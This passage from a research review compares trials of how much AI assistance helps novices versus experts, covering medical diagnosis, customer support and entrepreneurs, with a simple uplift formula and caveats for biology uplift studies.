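The largest trial has no published results yet on who gained. The website Syfrah (2025) reproduces its registry entry, which describes 6,360 adults in mainland China who each read about one of 48 illnesses. They guessed the diagnosis and how urgently the patient needed care, then used either the DeepSeek LLM or a search engine and answered again. The first answer measures what people knew before using either tool, but it is noisy because it covers only one illness. People who were right the first time also cannot improve.

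The exclusion rules could distort that comparison. The researchers drop people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the LLM group who finished in under six. This removes more hurried people from the LLM group, which would make the LLM look better if hurried people do worse. The registry entry lists 33 experienced doctors who answered the same cases, apparently without AI. Like Zhang's trial, this one can therefore compare novices who have AI with experts who don't, but it can't measure how much AI helps the experts.

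### Customer-support agents and Kenyan entrepreneurs

The best-known evidence that novices gain most is *Generative AI at Work* (2025). Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and an AI tool that suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Novices' productivity rose about twice as much as the average. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

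The company introduced the tool in stages instead of assigning it at random, and the comparison was with agents doing their normal job, not with people told to search the web. The tool was built for this work and seems to have spread the best agents' habits to the others, so newer agents could get ready-made expertise they could send to customers almost unchanged. Allu and Kagan cite later field studies of customer service, by Zhang and Narayandas in 2025 and by Ni and colleagues at Alibaba in 2026, that also found that AI suggestions improve agents' performance.

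Otis, Clarke and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023). They randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either business advice from a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no significant effect on revenue and profit over five months. But businesses that had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly lost about 8%.

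Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs both asked the assistant for help. According to the researchers' exploratory reading of the messages, the weaker ones did worse because they asked about much harder problems. If so, who gained depended on the type of question, and prior performance may only have predicted which questions people asked. The control group had a guide but no instruction to search the web, so this study doesn't compare the assistant with internet search either.

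### What seems to decide who gains more

Three features of a task could explain much of this disagreement: whether people can use the AI's answer as it stands, whether they notice when it is wrong, and how hard it is to find the answer by search. A simple formula shows how these combine. Let s be a person's chance of success with search alone and q the chance that the model's answer is right. Let u be the chance that the person can make use of a right answer, and k the chance that they notice when an answer has failed them and go back to searching. Then

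chance of success with AI = q × u + (1 − q × u) × k × s

and the uplift is this figure minus s. In the invented examples below, the model is right 70% of the time, experts can use every right answer, and novices never notice a failure.

| Task | Novices, search → AI | Experts, search → AI | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy the answer, and experts miss errors too | 20% → 70% | 60% → 70% | Novices |
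| Anyone can copy the answer, but experts notice every error | 20% → 70% | 60% → 88% | Novices |
| Experts notice every error, and novices can use only 30% of right answers | 20% → 21% | 60% → 88% | Experts |
| Experts notice every error, and novices search nearly as well as experts | 50% → 70% | 60% → 88% | Experts |

Experts can catch every mistake the model makes and still gain less than novices. When anyone can copy the answer and search is hard for novices, such experts gain 28 points and novices gain 50, because novices start much lower. Experts gain more than novices if novices cannot use what the model gives them, or if novices could have done nearly as well by searching. The formula probably overstates the experts' gain, because it assumes that they search as successfully on the questions the model gets wrong as on the others, and those questions are probably harder for everyone.

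Customer support resembles the task where anyone can copy the answer. The entrepreneurs' results fit the task where novices can use few of the answers, because they have to adapt general business advice to their own shops. The political trial looks like a case where search is easy for nearly everyone and AI adds little.

Non-experts, at least, seem to be poor at noticing errors. The health overviews misled them without lowering their confidence. Allu and Kagan also describe a shopping experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) in which users accepted the model's answer on an item it reliably got wrong.

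These matches are after-the-fact explanations, and the trials differ in many other ways. A proper test would randomly vary one feature at a time within a single trial. For example, researchers could give all participants the same AI answers but let half submit them directly and make the other half adapt them to a specific case.

### What does not carry over to biology

The trial that showed people a wrong health overview and the trial that gave them search tips each asked one yes-or-no question, which people could answer in a few minutes and would get right half the time by guessing. Biology uplift tasks can take hours, or weeks in a laboratory, and have many steps where an error can go unnoticed. Someone who believes a wrong overview gets one answer wrong, but a wrong instruction early in a laboratory procedure can spoil everything after it.

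None of these trials with a search control gave AI to people comparable to PhD biologists. Anand and Idan's "advanced" students were mostly undergraduates who had passed a short quiz, so their result is weak evidence about whether years of training in a subject change the uplift. It is more useful as a reason to measure participants' skill with AI in biology trials.

Customer support agents also learn quickly whether a reply has solved the problem. In cell culture, a mistake may not show for days, and by then a novice may be unable to tell which step caused it. The support tool could also learn from records of many similar conversations, whereas a general chatbot has no such record of a particular laboratory's work. Developers also train models to refuse some biology requests, but refusals are rarely an issue when someone asks about meal plans or concert tickets.

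The losses among weaker users may not apply to biology either. Anand and Idan's students with ChatGPT could not turn to a textbook or a video when the chatbot was unhelpful, and Allu and Kagan found no loss once people had the menus as well as the chat. A biology participant who gets no useful help from an LLM can go back to searching, so poor AI skill seems more likely to reduce the uplift to zero than to make it negative, except where the model is wrong and the participant does not notice.
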